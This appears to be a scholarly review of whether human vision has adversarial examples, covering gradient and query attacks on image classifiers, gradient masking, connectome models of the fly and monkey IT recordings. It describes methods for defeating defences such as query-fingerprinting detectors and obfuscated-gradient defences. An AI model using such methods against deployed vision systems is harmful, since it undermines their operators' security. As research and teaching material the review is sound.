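# Whether human brains lack adversarial examples or merely resist the attacks we can mount

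## What would count as an adversarial example for a human brain?

An adversarial example is an input changed by a small, deliberately chosen amount so that a system that handled the original correctly gets it wrong. The best-known cases are photographs altered to mislead artificial neural networks, the programs behind most automatic image recognition. According to Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, the term comes from a 2013 paper in which Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too small to see could make a network misclassify an image. Battista Biggio's group had published similar attacks earlier that year. More than a decade of work has not removed the problem from networks. People usually notice nothing unusual in the altered images. Human vision may be free of such weaknesses, or it may have weaknesses of its own that nobody can yet look for.

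*Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (Wichmann and Geirhos, 2023) gives a typical adversarial example. Changing each pixel value in a photograph of bananas by at most 1 per cent of its range made ResNet-50, a widely used network, label the photograph a baseball, a power drill or an African crocodile, depending on the change. A person sees bananas in the original and all three altered versions. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) reproduces an older example, in which a network labels a panda a gibbon after a change too faint for an ordinary 8-bit image file to store. Even when the change is magnified until it is visible, it has no structure that a person can recognise.

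### How an attack finds the change

A computer represents a colour photograph as a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue), here on a scale from 0 to 1. Many networks take photographs 224 pixels wide and 224 high, which contain 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. A classifier is a function that turns such a list into a score for each category and picks the category with the highest score. In a neural network, the function contains millions of adjustable numbers called weights. To set them, a training algorithm runs labelled photographs through the network and computes the loss, a number that is large when the right category gets a low score. The algorithm then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. It gets these directions from the gradient, a list of slopes, one per weight, giving how fast the loss rises or falls as that weight changes.

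Kriegeskorte (2015) explains in *Deep Neural Networks* that the algorithm normally used to find small changes to a network's weights that reduce an error can also find small changes to an image that create one. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes how the error changes with each of the image's 150,528 pixel values.

The slopes may each be tiny, but their effects add up. Suppose a score were just a weighted sum of 150,528 pixel values, with every weight of size m, some positive and some negative. Changing each value by 0.01, upward where its weight is positive and downward where it is negative, would raise the score by 0.01 × 150,528 × m, or about 1,505m. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 3.9m. Real networks are more complicated, although Kriegeskorte mentions the weighted sums inside them as one suspected reason they are so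 easy to fool. Tolerance of random noise is therefore poor evidence that a network or a person would tolerate a deliberately chosen change.

The standard attack, projected gradient descent, takes many small steps of this kind. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, who used it to make images for human viewers, write it as

$$\delta_{k+1} = \mathrm{Proj}_{\epsilon}\big(\delta_k + \eta\,\nabla_{\delta} L(f(x+\delta_k),\,y)\big)$$

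Here x is the original image, y its correct label, f the classifier, L the loss, and δ_k the change to the image after k steps. The gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η sets the step length. The projection then keeps the change within the perturbation budget ε, the largest change the attacker may make. Gaziv and colleagues used from 200 steps at their smallest budget to 2,000 at their largest.

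As written, the procedure is an untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong answer. For a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong category in advance, puts it in place of y, and goes down the slope instead of up. Goodfellow gives the example of an intruder at a face-recognition lock, who has to be mistaken for someone with access rather than for a random stranger. An untargeted attack on a person looking at the bananas succeeds if she stops reporting bananas, while a targeted attack succeeds only if she reports the category the attacker chose.

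### How small is small?

Budgets are commonly stated in one of two units. The L-infinity norm of a change is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is the square root of the summed squared changes, which is the straight-line distance between two images treated as points in a space of 150,528 dimensions. Benchmarks for networks often use L-infinity, but the human experiments of Gaziv and colleagues use L2. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2022) also uses L2 for its monkey recordings. Comparing either set of results with an L-infinity benchmark therefore requires a conversion.

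If each of n values changes by the same amount a, the L2 norm of the change is a√n. For a 224 by 224 colour image, √n is about 388, so an L-infinity budget of 0.01 allows an L2 change of at most about 3.9. An L2 change of 30 spread evenly over the image changes each value by about 0.077, or about 20 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

| Change to a 224 × 224 colour image | L-infinity | L2 |
|---|---|---|
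| One pixel from black to white | 1 | 1.7 |
| Every value by 0.01 | 0.01 | 3.9 |
| Every value by 4/255 | 0.016 | 6.1 |
| Every value by 8/255 | 0.031 | 12.2 |
| Every value by about 20/255 | 0.077 | 30 |
| Typical gap between two photographs (Gaziv and colleagues) | varies | 130 |
| All black to all white | 1 | 388 |

Guo and colleagues describe an L2 change of 1 as barely noticeable to people.

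The conversion has limits because an L2 budget puts no separate cap on any one value. An attacker with a budget of 30 could instead turn 300 pixels from black to white, a patch of roughly 17 by 17, and leave the rest of the picture alone. The same L-infinity budget also allows a larger L2 change on a larger image. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, work mainly with images of 32 by 32 pixels and an L-infinity budget of 8/255, which allows an L2 change of 1.7 at that size and 12.2 at 224 by 224.

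### The crocodile conjecture

Wichmann and Geirhos carry the machine definition over to people without altering it. Take an arbitrary image i with correct label l, which the classifier gets right, so that f(i) = l. An untargeted adversarial example is an image i + δ such that

$$f(i+\delta) \neq l \quad\text{and}\quad \|\delta\|_p \leq \epsilon$$

where p names the norm. For a targeted example, choose a category t other than l beforehand and require f(i + δ) = t within the same budget. When the classifier is a person, f is what she reports on seeing the image.

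What counts as an adversarial example depends mostly on the budget, which limits how much an attacker may change the image. Without one, an attacker could replace the bananas with a photograph of a crocodile. Wichmann and Geirhos believe that no change within an L-infinity budget of 0.01, which was enough to defeat ResNet-50, would make a person classify the bananas as a crocodile. They call this the crocodile conjecture and extend it to arbitrary images and categories. They concede that the answer is, strictly speaking, unknown. They would change their minds if people chose crocodile in a forced choice between banana and crocodile, with the image at the centre of gaze for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds and the same L-infinity budget.

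The viewing conditions exclude mistakes caused more by a poor look than by the altered pixels, since people who glimpse a picture, or see it only from the corner of the eye, make errors on unaltered photographs too. The formula treats f as a fixed function, but people answer differently on different occasions, and an observer with no idea what she saw will press "crocodile" half the time if there are only two buttons. For a convincing result, observers would have to report a crocodile well over half the time on an image whose original they almost always call a banana.

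Nobody can settle the matter by trying every permitted image. On a display with 256 levels per colour, an attacker working within the budget can change each value by at most two levels in either direction. That leaves about five options for each of 150,528 values, so the number of candidate images has roughly 105,000 digits.

The positive argument for the conjecture is that people recognise objects mainly by shape, and a tiny change to a picture cannot alter an object's outline much. Geirhos and co-workers had earlier made pictures that combine the outline of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People identified them almost entirely by shape, whereas networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, went by texture in 57 to 83 per cent of cases, depending on the network. This is a good reason to expect attacks that work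 through texture to fail on people, but a weaker reason to expect every attack to fail, because the brain's estimate of an outline could change even if the outline in the picture does not.

### Mistakes that do not qualify

People often misidentify things in pictures, and some authors call such pictures adversarial. Wichmann and Geirhos think this usage has muddled the debate. They argue that the unmodified photographs in a well-known dataset called "Natural Adversarial Examples" are simply hard, and that errors on hard images are a normal part of perception in both brains and machines. They also exclude ambiguous pictures, such as the drawing that looks like either a rabbit or a duck. The ambiguity comes from that particular picture, whereas an attack on a network can start from almost any photograph.

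Wichmann and Geirhos exclude known visual illusions for the same reason. The Kanizsa triangle, in which notched discs make people see a triangle that is not there, depends on one particular arrangement of shapes. No known illusion provides a way to make people see any photograph as belonging to any chosen category by changing it slightly. Wichmann and Geirhos allow that human adversarial examples, if people had any, might count as a new type of illusion.

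Goodfellow, who coined the term "adversarial example", writes that the field has no agreed definition and prefers a broad one: an input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake, even if the change isn't small. He counts a photograph he took of an apple in a mesh bag to confuse an image tagger. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, likens illusions to adversarial examples because both often exploit processing that normally improves perception but goes wrong on unusual input.

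Under the broad definition, people obviously have adversarial examples. The narrow one allows a comparison between brain and network because it sets the same budget and task for both. Its inequality requires a small harmful change to exist for a given image, and the word "arbitrary" adds the requirement that such changes exist for nearly all images. A person whom a tiny change could mislead on only one photograph in a thousand would satisfy the inequality for that photograph but would be far less vulnerable than ResNet-50.

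### Wrong by what standard?

When a network labels a picture of bananas a crocodile, researchers know it is wrong because people see bananas. *Adversarial Gain* (2018) points out that the labels in image datasets generally come from what people perceive, not from independently verified truth. If the right answer is whatever people see, people cannot be wrong, and a human adversarial example is impossible by definition. For this reason, Elsayed and colleagues insist that an adversarial example is one that causes a mistake, not one that causes a departure from human judgement. Some tasks have an obvious standard for mistakes. Whether a number is prime, for example, does not depend on what a hurried person answers. The standard is harder to set for an altered photograph, because the image probably no longer records any real scene.

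The usual substitute is the photograph's original label. This works as long as the change is too small to alter what the picture shows, and Goodfellow describes norm budgets as a way to ensure that. On his account, images close to a labelled photograph inherit its label, and the budget should be as large as possible without changing the class. Budgets were therefore never meant to guarantee that changes are invisible, though people often read them that way. The assumption that the label still applies looks safe at an L-infinity budget of 0.01 but can fail at larger ones. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) found that common attacks on networks produce some images whose human label no longer matches the label used for scoring. We could say that these images fooled people or that the attack turned them into pictures of something else, and we can't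 tell from people's responses alone which description is right.

Another standard is the answer an observer gives with no time limit. Elsayed and colleagues showed altered images for only 63 or 71 milliseconds, and judged that the changes were generally too small to alter an unhurried observer's answer. They could therefore say that they had misled the hurried viewers without changing the true class. This standard fails if an altered image misleads unhurried observers too, because nobody would be left to mark their answer wrong. Elsayed and colleagues accept that experiments of that kind will need a better source of truth than human labels.

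The original scene can help settle what an image shows. If the camera was pointed at bananas, the photograph still shows bananas after a change of two brightness levels. This argument weakens once the attacker can make changes large enough to paint in visible scales and teeth. Other observers can also help. If an image built for one person led that person to report a crocodile after a long look, while everyone else still saw bananas, we could easily conclude that the person was wrong, even without a theory of what makes a picture a picture of bananas.

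### The absence view and the access view

The absence view holds that human vision has few or no adversarial examples at budgets that defeat standard networks (those trained without any defence against attack). Wichmann and Geirhos state this view most plainly. They take the contrast between the network and the person looking at the bananas at face value, as a substantial difference in how the two systems process images.

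On the access view, human vision does have such examples, and people are protected mainly because attackers cannot find them. Kriegeskorte set out an early version in 2015 as an intriguing possibility. Attacks on networks use full knowledge of the connections, which neither psychology nor physiology can supply for a brain, so biological vision may be susceptible without anyone having noticed. The weaknesses might be peculiar to one brain, so that an image made to fool one person would not affect another, and exploiting them might also require holding the image precisely still on the retina. He adds that the purpose of vision is to work under natural conditions, not to resist a saboteur with complete inside knowledge. He also thought such weak points seemed inevitable in any system that learns from limited examples, a claim that researchers have since tried to make exact with theorems.

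Some defences for neural networks deny the attacker a useful gradient without making the network's decisions any more secure, a failure that Goodfellow discusses under the name gradient masking. A transfer attack, computed on one system and then tried on another, exposes this failure because it still works. On the access view, the brain is in this position by accident. This is harder to diagnose in brains than in networks, because attacks made on standard networks mostly fail on people. That could mean that human brains have no adversarial examples. Elsayed and colleagues also raise the possibility that people with time to look remain highly vulnerable, and that attacks fail to transfer because the brain, with its feedback connections, is built so differently from the networks used to compute them.

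Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) return to Kriegeskorte's suggestion in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* and find it still undecided. Their experiment shows how much can depend on the choice of target. They took four networks made robust by adversarial training, which uses attacked images to keep a network's answers stable within a chosen budget. A search procedure generated 1,008 images on which two of the four disagreed, and 60 people chose between the two categories. Each network matched people's choices 49 to 51 per cent of the time on images aimed at it, and 65 to 72 per cent of the time on images aimed at the others. The lower match is partly arithmetic, because each human answer must agree with one of the two opposed networks, so their average has to be near half. Still, a network that categorised as people do could have scored about 86 per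 cent on the images aimed at it, and none came close. Nobody has yet aimed a comparable search at an individual person. The search created new images instead of slightly altering photographs, so the results bear on targeting but not on budgets.

One can also take a graded position between the two views and ask how large a chosen change must be before it alters a person's answer. Guo and colleagues treat neurons this way, measuring how far a response can move at each budget. Gaziv and colleagues study whole observers and report that changes computed on robust networks alter what people say they see at an L2 budget of 30, far below the typical gap of 130 between photographs. This finding is consistent with the crocodile conjecture, because a change of 30 is nearly eight times the largest that the conjecture allows.

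A successful attack would show that human brains have adversarial examples, but a failed attack proves little. Salvatore and colleagues define a network's robust accuracy as the share of test images for which no change within the budget fools the network. Nobody can search every possible change, so in practice researchers measure the share that survives the best known attacks, and a better attack can only lower that score. Tests on people have the same limit. Salvatore and colleagues hedge for this reason when they write that networks are nowhere near as robust as human vision, "or at least" that what fools networks does not fool people.

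Support for the absence view would have to come from attacks that keep improving but stop succeeding with smaller changes. Researchers can build a surrogate model, a network that imitates a particular target, and compute attacks on it. If surrogates came to predict a person's responses very closely, and the smallest change that altered her answers levelled off well above an L-infinity budget of 0.01, that would be strong evidence of real robustness. On the graded position, that level would also mark where human vulnerability begins. If the smallest effective change instead kept shrinking toward the budgets that defeat standard networks, that would support the access view. A single successful banana test would refute the crocodile conjecture, but to show a weakness like that of networks, the same method would also have to work from most starting photographs.

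The absence view is easier to refute, since a single image could be strong evidence against it. The access view is hard to refute at present because it predicts that attacks will keep failing until someone has a nearly complete description of a particular brain.

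## Why can't the usual attacks be run on a person?

Someone attacking a network on their own computer has several advantages, none of which is fully available with a person in a laboratory. They have the network's parameters and can use them to compute gradients. They can test as many inputs as they like and get a graded score for each. The same input always produces the same output, and earlier inputs don't affect later results.

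Parameters matter mainly because an attacker can use them to compute gradients. One backward pass through a network shows how a small change to each of the 150,528 pixel values would affect the output, and it takes about as much computation as classifying the image a few times. Experimenters can record from parts of a brain or stimulate them, but no instrument measures how a person's answer depends on each pixel.

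Without access to the target's parameters, an attacker has to use a query attack and learn only from the target's answers. In the easier kind, the attacker sees graded scores. If a network's confidence in "banana" drops from 0.913 to 0.912, the attacker can learn from the drop even though the label is the same. In the harder kind, called a hard-label attack, the attacker sees only the winning category, which is also what an experimenter gets when a person answers by pressing a button. Experimenters can ask people how sure they are, but people can't report a change as small as 0.001.

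A network normally gives the same score to the same image every time, and most query attacks depend on this. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (2021) reports that adding a little random noise to each incoming image neutralised most of these attacks, because the network no longer scored exactly the image the attacker had sent. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, found that the protection depends on how large the defender's noise is relative to the attacker's test changes. An attacker can therefore counter the noise by making larger test changes. Against a person, these soon have to be much larger than the budget of interest.

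Nervous systems far simpler than ours also respond variably to the same stimulation. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) stimulated single neurons in 113 roundworms and recorded how other neurons responded. For most pairs, the second neuron responded on some occasions and not on others, and the size, timing and direction of the response changed. The researchers suspect that the animal's current state, its recent history and differences between individual worms contribute to this variation.

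People also change during an experiment. Staring at a pattern temporarily lowers sensitivity to it, practice improves difficult judgements, and boredom makes them worse. Memory is a particular problem for an attacker because successive images are nearly identical, and someone who has recognised the bananas once will probably keep seeing them. Using new volunteers avoids this problem, but their brains differ. Pooling their answers can reveal shared weaknesses but averages away those peculiar to one person, which are the kind Kriegeskorte thought possible.

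### Counting the questions

Suppose a volunteer could report her confidence exactly and consistently. The attacker changes one pixel value slightly, asks for her confidence, restores the value and moves on to the next. For an image with 150,528 pixel values, at two seconds per answer, estimating one gradient would take about 84 hours, or ten and a half days at eight hours a day. The attacks that Gaziv and colleagues computed on networks took at least 200 steps, each with a new gradient, so the same attack on her would take at least 5.7 years at that pace, working every day. Two seconds is optimistic, since trials in the experiment by Elsayed and colleagues lasted roughly three to four seconds. Each person in that experiment completed between 140 and 950 trials.

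Now suppose, more realistically, that she presses one of two buttons and her answers vary. A small influence is easiest to detect when she is close to undecided. Elsayed and colleagues showed pictures briefly partly for this reason: people who already make some mistakes on unaltered photographs leave room for a small effect to show. To find out whether a change moves her choices from 50 to 51 per cent, the attacker collects n answers with the change and n without it. The standard error of the difference, which measures how far chance alone typically moves it, is

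$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{n} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5}{n}}$$

With 20,000 answers per condition, the standard error of the difference is 0.005, so a shift of one percentage point is two standard errors, roughly the usual threshold for treating a difference as real. An experiment of that size would still miss a true one-point shift about half the time. Detecting it four times in five takes about 39,000 answers per condition. If all 38 people in the experiment by Elsayed and colleagues had completed 950 trials, they would have produced 36,100 answers in total.

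Changing a single pixel value would almost certainly shift a person's choices by far less than one percentage point, and detecting a shift a tenth as large takes a hundred times as many answers. Even with 20,000 answers per pixel value, measuring one gradient this way would take more than 570 years.

### Cheaper searches

Query attacks on networks need far fewer questions because they change many pixel values at once. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) analyses one such method, Sign-OPT. Sign-OPT starts with a direction of change that eventually makes the network give a wrong label, and finds the distance at which the label flips. It then tilts the direction slightly at random and uses one question to get the network's label at the same distance along the new direction. A wrong label means the tilt has brought the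 boundary between labels closer, and a right one means it has not. Sign-OPT adds up the tilts, each with a plus or minus sign according to the answer, to get a rough gradient.

Ma and colleagues derive how rough it is. For q random directions at right angles to one another, in an image with d values, the expected cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}[\gamma] = \sqrt{q}\,\frac{\Gamma(d/2)}{\Gamma((d+1)/2)\sqrt{\pi}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2q}{\pi d}}$$

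where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. A cosine of 1 means that the two directions coincide, and 0 means that they are at right angles. Two hundred questions give a cosine of about 0.20 for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, but only 0.03 for one of 224 by 224. A small step along the second estimate achieves about 3 per cent of what an equally long step along the true gradient would. This is still enough to make progress. After 1,000 questions, the average L2 change that Sign-OPT needed to fool ResNet-101, a larger relative of ResNet-50, was 37. After 10,000 it was 4.8.

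The method would work much less well on a person, because nearly all its questions fall at the boundary between two labels, where a person's answers are closest to random. If only 60 per cent of the answers were right, the wrong ones would cancel out most of the right ones, and an equally good gradient estimate would take about 25 times as many questions. At 51 per cent, it would take about 2,500 times as many.

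Attackers can also search fewer dimensions. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that starts with a pattern based on the image's own mix of coarse and fine detail and the kinds of detail networks are sensitive to. The attack then reverses the change in whole runs of neighbouring values at once, which cuts the search from about 150,000 dimensions to between 6,000 and 20,000. With an L-infinity budget of 0.05, it fooled ResNet-50 on 55 per cent of images within 50 queries and on 92 per cent within 500. It fooled an adversarially trained network on about half the images within 1,000 queries, and Google's commercial image-labelling service on every image tested, after 19 queries on average.

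A third way to reduce the number of questions is to use a surrogate model, whose gradients the attacker can compute without questioning the target and use as a first guess. With five surrogates, Ma and colleagues brought the average change for ResNet-101 down to 5.4 after 2,000 questions, compared with 21 without surrogates. The choice of surrogate matters. They also attacked a vision transformer, which has a different architecture. With ResNet-50 as the only surrogate, the average change after 10,000 questions was 5.2, slightly worse than the 4.6 without one. Adding a second surrogate, a transformer, brought it down to 3.6. The attack uses extra questions to decide how much to rely on a surrogate, which probably explains why a poor one can do harm.

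| Task | Answers needed | Time at one answer every two seconds, eight hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient, one value at a time, exact confidence reports | 150,528 | 10.5 days |
| 200 such gradients | 30 million | 5.7 years |
| Test of one change for a one-point shift, two-way choice | 40,000 | 2.8 days |
| One gradient with 20,000 two-way answers per value | 3 billion | over 570 years |
| Sign-OPT on ResNet-101 (Ma and colleagues) | 10,000 | 5.6 hours |
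| The same target with five surrogates (Ma and colleagues) | 2,000 | 1.1 hours |
| ResNet-50, 92 per cent success (Liu and colleagues) | 500 | 17 minutes |

The last three rows are a problem for the simplest version of the access view, on which people are safe because nobody can ask them enough questions. If people answered as steadily as ResNet-50 and had similar weaknesses in similar places, an attacker could find many of those weaknesses in an afternoon. A limit on questions therefore can't by itself explain why people seem so much safer, and the access view must also rely on noisy answers, observers who change, or weaknesses that attacks on networks aren't designed to find. But the attacks in those rows could succeed with any wrong label, whereas the crocodile conjecture concerns a category chosen in advance, which is harder to reach. Against the vision transformer, Sign-OPT still needed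 an average change of 13.9 after 10,000 questions when the attacker chose the wrong label, about three times as much as when any wrong label would do.

A machine's memory is easier to get around than a person's. Blacklight, a defence for networks, stores fingerprints of recent queries and raises an alarm when too many match. It caught nearly every run of the older attacks. When Liu and colleagues added random noise to each query, Blacklight caught none of their attacks, and up to 43 per cent of them succeeded within 100 queries. A little noise changes a fingerprint, but it would not stop a person from recognising a picture of bananas she saw a minute ago.

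Surrogates are the most promising way around these limits, because an attacker can do most of the search on them without testing the person. Guo and colleagues have already used networks to compute image changes that alter the responses of single neurons in monkeys. It is unclear whether any network resembles human vision closely enough to work on people. Wichmann and Geirhos call current networks promising but not yet adequate models of how people recognise objects. They also distinguish a model, which embodies a theory, from a tool, which only has to be useful. An attacker needs only a tool, but it has to predict how tiny, deliberately chosen changes affect a person, and a network that predicts responses to ordinary photographs well may still fail at this.

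### What hidden gradients taught researchers

Attacks on networks can also fail because the attacker is following a bad gradient. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted that year by a leading machine-learning conference, all of which were claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the network. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for gradient masking that results from a defence's design. The paper's new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially.

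The defences hid their gradients in three ways, and the attackers got around each differently. Some defences included a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding each pixel value. The attackers ran the real defence forward but replaced that step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. Other defences were random, so the attackers averaged the gradient over many random draws. Others passed the image through a long chain of computations, which made gradients shrink to nothing or grow without limit, so the attackers rewrote the problem to avoid the chain.

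One of the random defences resized each image by a random amount and placed it at a random position in a larger frame. Its designers reported that the network still classified 32.8 per cent of images correctly under their strongest attack, and they thought an attack covering more of the random choices would be computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues used an attack that averaged over those choices and reduced accuracy to zero.

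The same thing happened six years later. A defence named "ensemble everything everywhere" gave a network noisy copies of each image at several resolutions and combined predictions from its different layers. Attacks with no limit on how much they could change an image produced pictures that people could recognise as the target category, which seemed a sign of robustness. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) reduced the defence's accuracy under attack from 62 to 11 per cent on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The paper warns that arguments based on the human visual system can build intuition but are not trustworthy evidence of robustness. The first version of the paper's attack was also flawed, because a bug allowed changes ten times larger than the limit.

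Brains have counterparts to all three ways of hiding a gradient. Neurons mostly communicate in all-or-nothing spikes, their responses vary, and signals pass repeatedly through feedback loops. Gradient attacks might therefore fail on a brain even if it wasn't robust, so their failure would be only weak evidence that brains lack adversarial examples.

The record of broken defences, however, is a poor guide to how likely a brain is to have hidden weaknesses. Engineers added those defences to networks already known to be vulnerable, so when a defence failed, the original weakness was still there. Nobody has shown that human vision has a comparable weakness beneath its noise. Some defences in the 2018 study also held up. A network protected by adversarial training, which changes the network itself, still classified 47 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly at a budget of 8/255, and Athalye and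 colleagues could not refute the claims made by the method's designers. Surviving a serious attack is some evidence of robustness, but the attacks on people so far have been weak by the standards applied to networks.

The remedies do not carry over well to people either. All of them required the attacker to run the defended network privately, as often as they liked, and to compute gradients inside it. An experimenter can also average over a person's variability, but only by collecting thousands of answers.

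Athalye and colleagues also list five warning signs that a defence is hiding its gradients. Two of them compare an attack that uses the target's own gradients with a different attack, so nobody can check them in people. Another sign is that an attack fails even when it can change the picture without limit. People don't show this sign, since anyone will report a crocodile if the attacker replaces the whole picture with one. But passing such checks doesn't rule out hidden gradients. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) shows that the five signs miss some cases, and it focuses on defences that add noise.

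People can be safe from attack without being robust. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence should not count as secure just because its designers assume an attacker who stops after a few thousand steps. The limits on attacking a person are real, not just assumed, and they protect people in practice even if adversarial examples exist. In principle, there could be some that no feasible computation could find. But this protection is no evidence for the absence view's claim that the brain represents images differently from a network.

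### What would white-box access to a brain require?

With white-box access, an attacker could compute how a small change to each pixel would alter a particular person's answer at a particular moment. A complete wiring diagram, or connectome, would not be enough for this, because knowing which neurons connect to which is a little like knowing a network's layout without its weights.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes what else a working copy of a brain would need. Electron microscopes can show individual synapses, the junctions between neurons, but reveal little of the chemistry that determines how strong a synapse is or how readily a neuron fires. *Disentangling how the brain is wired* adds that electron microscopy also misses electrical synapses and signals that spread through the fluid between cells. Recordings of activity could fill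 some of the gaps, but no method has yet captured individual spikes from more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Several sets of model parameters may fit even good recordings, so researchers also need to stimulate neurons and see how they respond. Most models still leave out neuromodulators, chemicals that change how whole circuits respond.

Mapping also destroys the brain. Researchers preserve it chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph them. An attacker would end up with the wiring of a dead person and would have to try the attack on somebody else. The attacker would also need to know exactly where the new target's eyes were pointing.

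The roundworm shows how much a wiring diagram can leave out. Researchers published its connectome almost 40 years ago, and Randi and colleagues compared it with signals they measured between 23,433 pairs of neurons. They built a model from the wiring, estimating the sign of each connection from gene activity, but it predicted response sizes less accurately than guessing the average for every pair. The fit remained poor even when they adjusted the strengths and signs of the known connections to match the data. Some of the mismatch came from chemical signals released outside synapses, since the wiring predicted responses somewhat better in mutant worms that lacked one form of this signalling. The measured signals also predicted the worms' spontaneous activity better than the anatomy did. This suggests that stimulating neurons and recording the responses would be more useful to an attacker than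 a better wiring diagram.

Wiring diagrams are useful for some predictions. *Connectomes*, a review, describes how researchers used a fruit fly's wiring diagram to predict that eight particular neurons would influence the circuit that triggers escape, which experiments later confirmed. But predicting that one group of neurons influences another is much easier than predicting exactly how an answer will change when thousands of inputs each change slightly.

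### A gradient attack on a model fly

Anyone who wants gradients from a connectome today has to fill in the missing values. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* assumes that neurons throughout the fly's brain are very simple, and does no training. The flyvis model covers the part of the fruit fly's visual system that detects motion, with about 45,000 neurons of 64 types. The connectome determines which neurons connect, and training sets 734 remaining values, including how quickly each type of neuron responds and how strongly one type affects another. Its developers trained flyvis to estimate motion in an animated film and released 50 versions with the same wiring but different trained values.

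*FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) ran projected gradient descent on ten of these versions. The input was a pattern of moving stripes, and the attack succeeded if the model's estimate of the direction of motion ended up more than 90 degrees from the true one. The smallest L-infinity budget that succeeded was between 0.21 and 0.27 of the stripes' contrast, the brightness difference between light and dark stripes. Ordinary networks trained on the same film needed between 0.13 and 0.25.

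The comparison gives little support to the idea that the fly's wiring makes the model robust. Reversing flyvis took up to twice as large a change as reversing an ordinary network with about the same number of trained values. This gap mostly disappeared with larger networks, and the largest did slightly better than flyvis at the two lowest contrasts, though Dhawan tested only two copies of it there. At full contrast, no change up to 0.5 reversed any of the ten versions of flyvis, while three of six ordinary networks failed. But the ordinary networks also differ from flyvis in how they handle time and how long they trained, so Dhawan does not attribute any difference in robustness to the wiring.

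These changes are also large compared with the ones that fool ResNet-50. At a contrast of 0.5, reversing flyvis's motion estimate took a change of about 0.14 on the 0 to 1 scale, nearly 14 times the budget in the crocodile conjecture. Dhawan also tried simply adding stripes that move the other way, which worked but took a change about twice as large. The attack probably found an efficient way to add real motion in the opposite direction, rather than a weakness unrelated to motion. Random noise of the same size as the successful attacks never reversed the estimate in 660 tries.

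The differences among the flyvis versions may matter more for the access view than the thresholds do. When Dhawan tried a change just large enough to reverse one version on another, it worked only 15 per cent of the time. The average cosine between the versions' gradients was 0.14. The changes that matter most therefore differed considerably between versions with identical wiring, so an attacker with a perfect wiring diagram could still compute the wrong attack. The gradients were still slightly similar, however, and even a weak guide can be a useful starting point for a query attack.

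None of this shows what would fool a fly. Training fitted the missing values to a film, not to recordings from flies, and an added decoder turned the neurons' activity into an estimate of motion. Real flies turn in response to a stationary pattern of repeating brightness ramps, as if it were moving. Only three of the model's 50 versions matched the fly's response to even one orientation of the pattern, and none matched it for both. Only 190 of 400 motion-detecting cells in the model preferred a direction within 45 degrees of the one that the same cells prefer in a fly. Dhawan cites theoretical work by Beiran and Litwin-Kumar showing that wiring alone often doesn't determine a network's activity, but that adding recordings from a few well-chosen neurons can.

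A direct test would show the altered stripes to real flies, which turn with the motion they see. Strong enough opposing stripes might well make flies turn the wrong way even without a hidden weakness, so the test should measure whether the computed changes reverse them at about half that strength, as they did in the model. If so, the model's gradients would be useful for a living visual system. If not, either flies lack the weakness or the model's gradients are wrong, and experimenters would need recordings from the flies to find out which.

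## How strongly do small image changes move neurons in the primate brain?

Experimenters can record directly from inferior temporal (IT) cortex, the last stage of the primate visual pathway for recognising objects, in macaque monkeys but not in healthy human volunteers. These recordings give an attacker much better feedback than a button press, because firing rates rise and fall by degrees and each viewing of an image gives a separate reading from every electrode.

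Guo and colleagues used such recordings to measure how far a small, well-chosen change to a photograph can move a neuron's response. They regard IT cortex as roughly equivalent to the last layer of a network before classification, so they compared IT neurons with the units in that layer. Earlier work on IT had mostly used large changes, such as moving, resizing or scrambling an object. Guo and colleagues write that they and others in the field had thought IT neurons were unlikely to respond to changes people can barely see.

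### Six days of attacks on one monkey

The recordings came from 21 sites in one animal. A site is the tissue around one electrode tip, and its signal usually combines several neighbouring neurons. Let r_i(x) be the response of site i to photograph x, and let σ_i be the standard deviation of its responses to many unaltered photographs. The normalised adversarial sensitivity at budget ε is

$$\tilde{s}_i(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{\sigma_i}\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon} \big|r_i(x) - r_i(x+\delta)\big|\Big]$$

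A value of 1 means that the worst image change within the budget shifts the site's response, on average, by one standard deviation of its normal responses. Dividing by σ_i puts neurons, whose responses are measured in spikes per second, on the same scale as network units, whose outputs have no physical unit.

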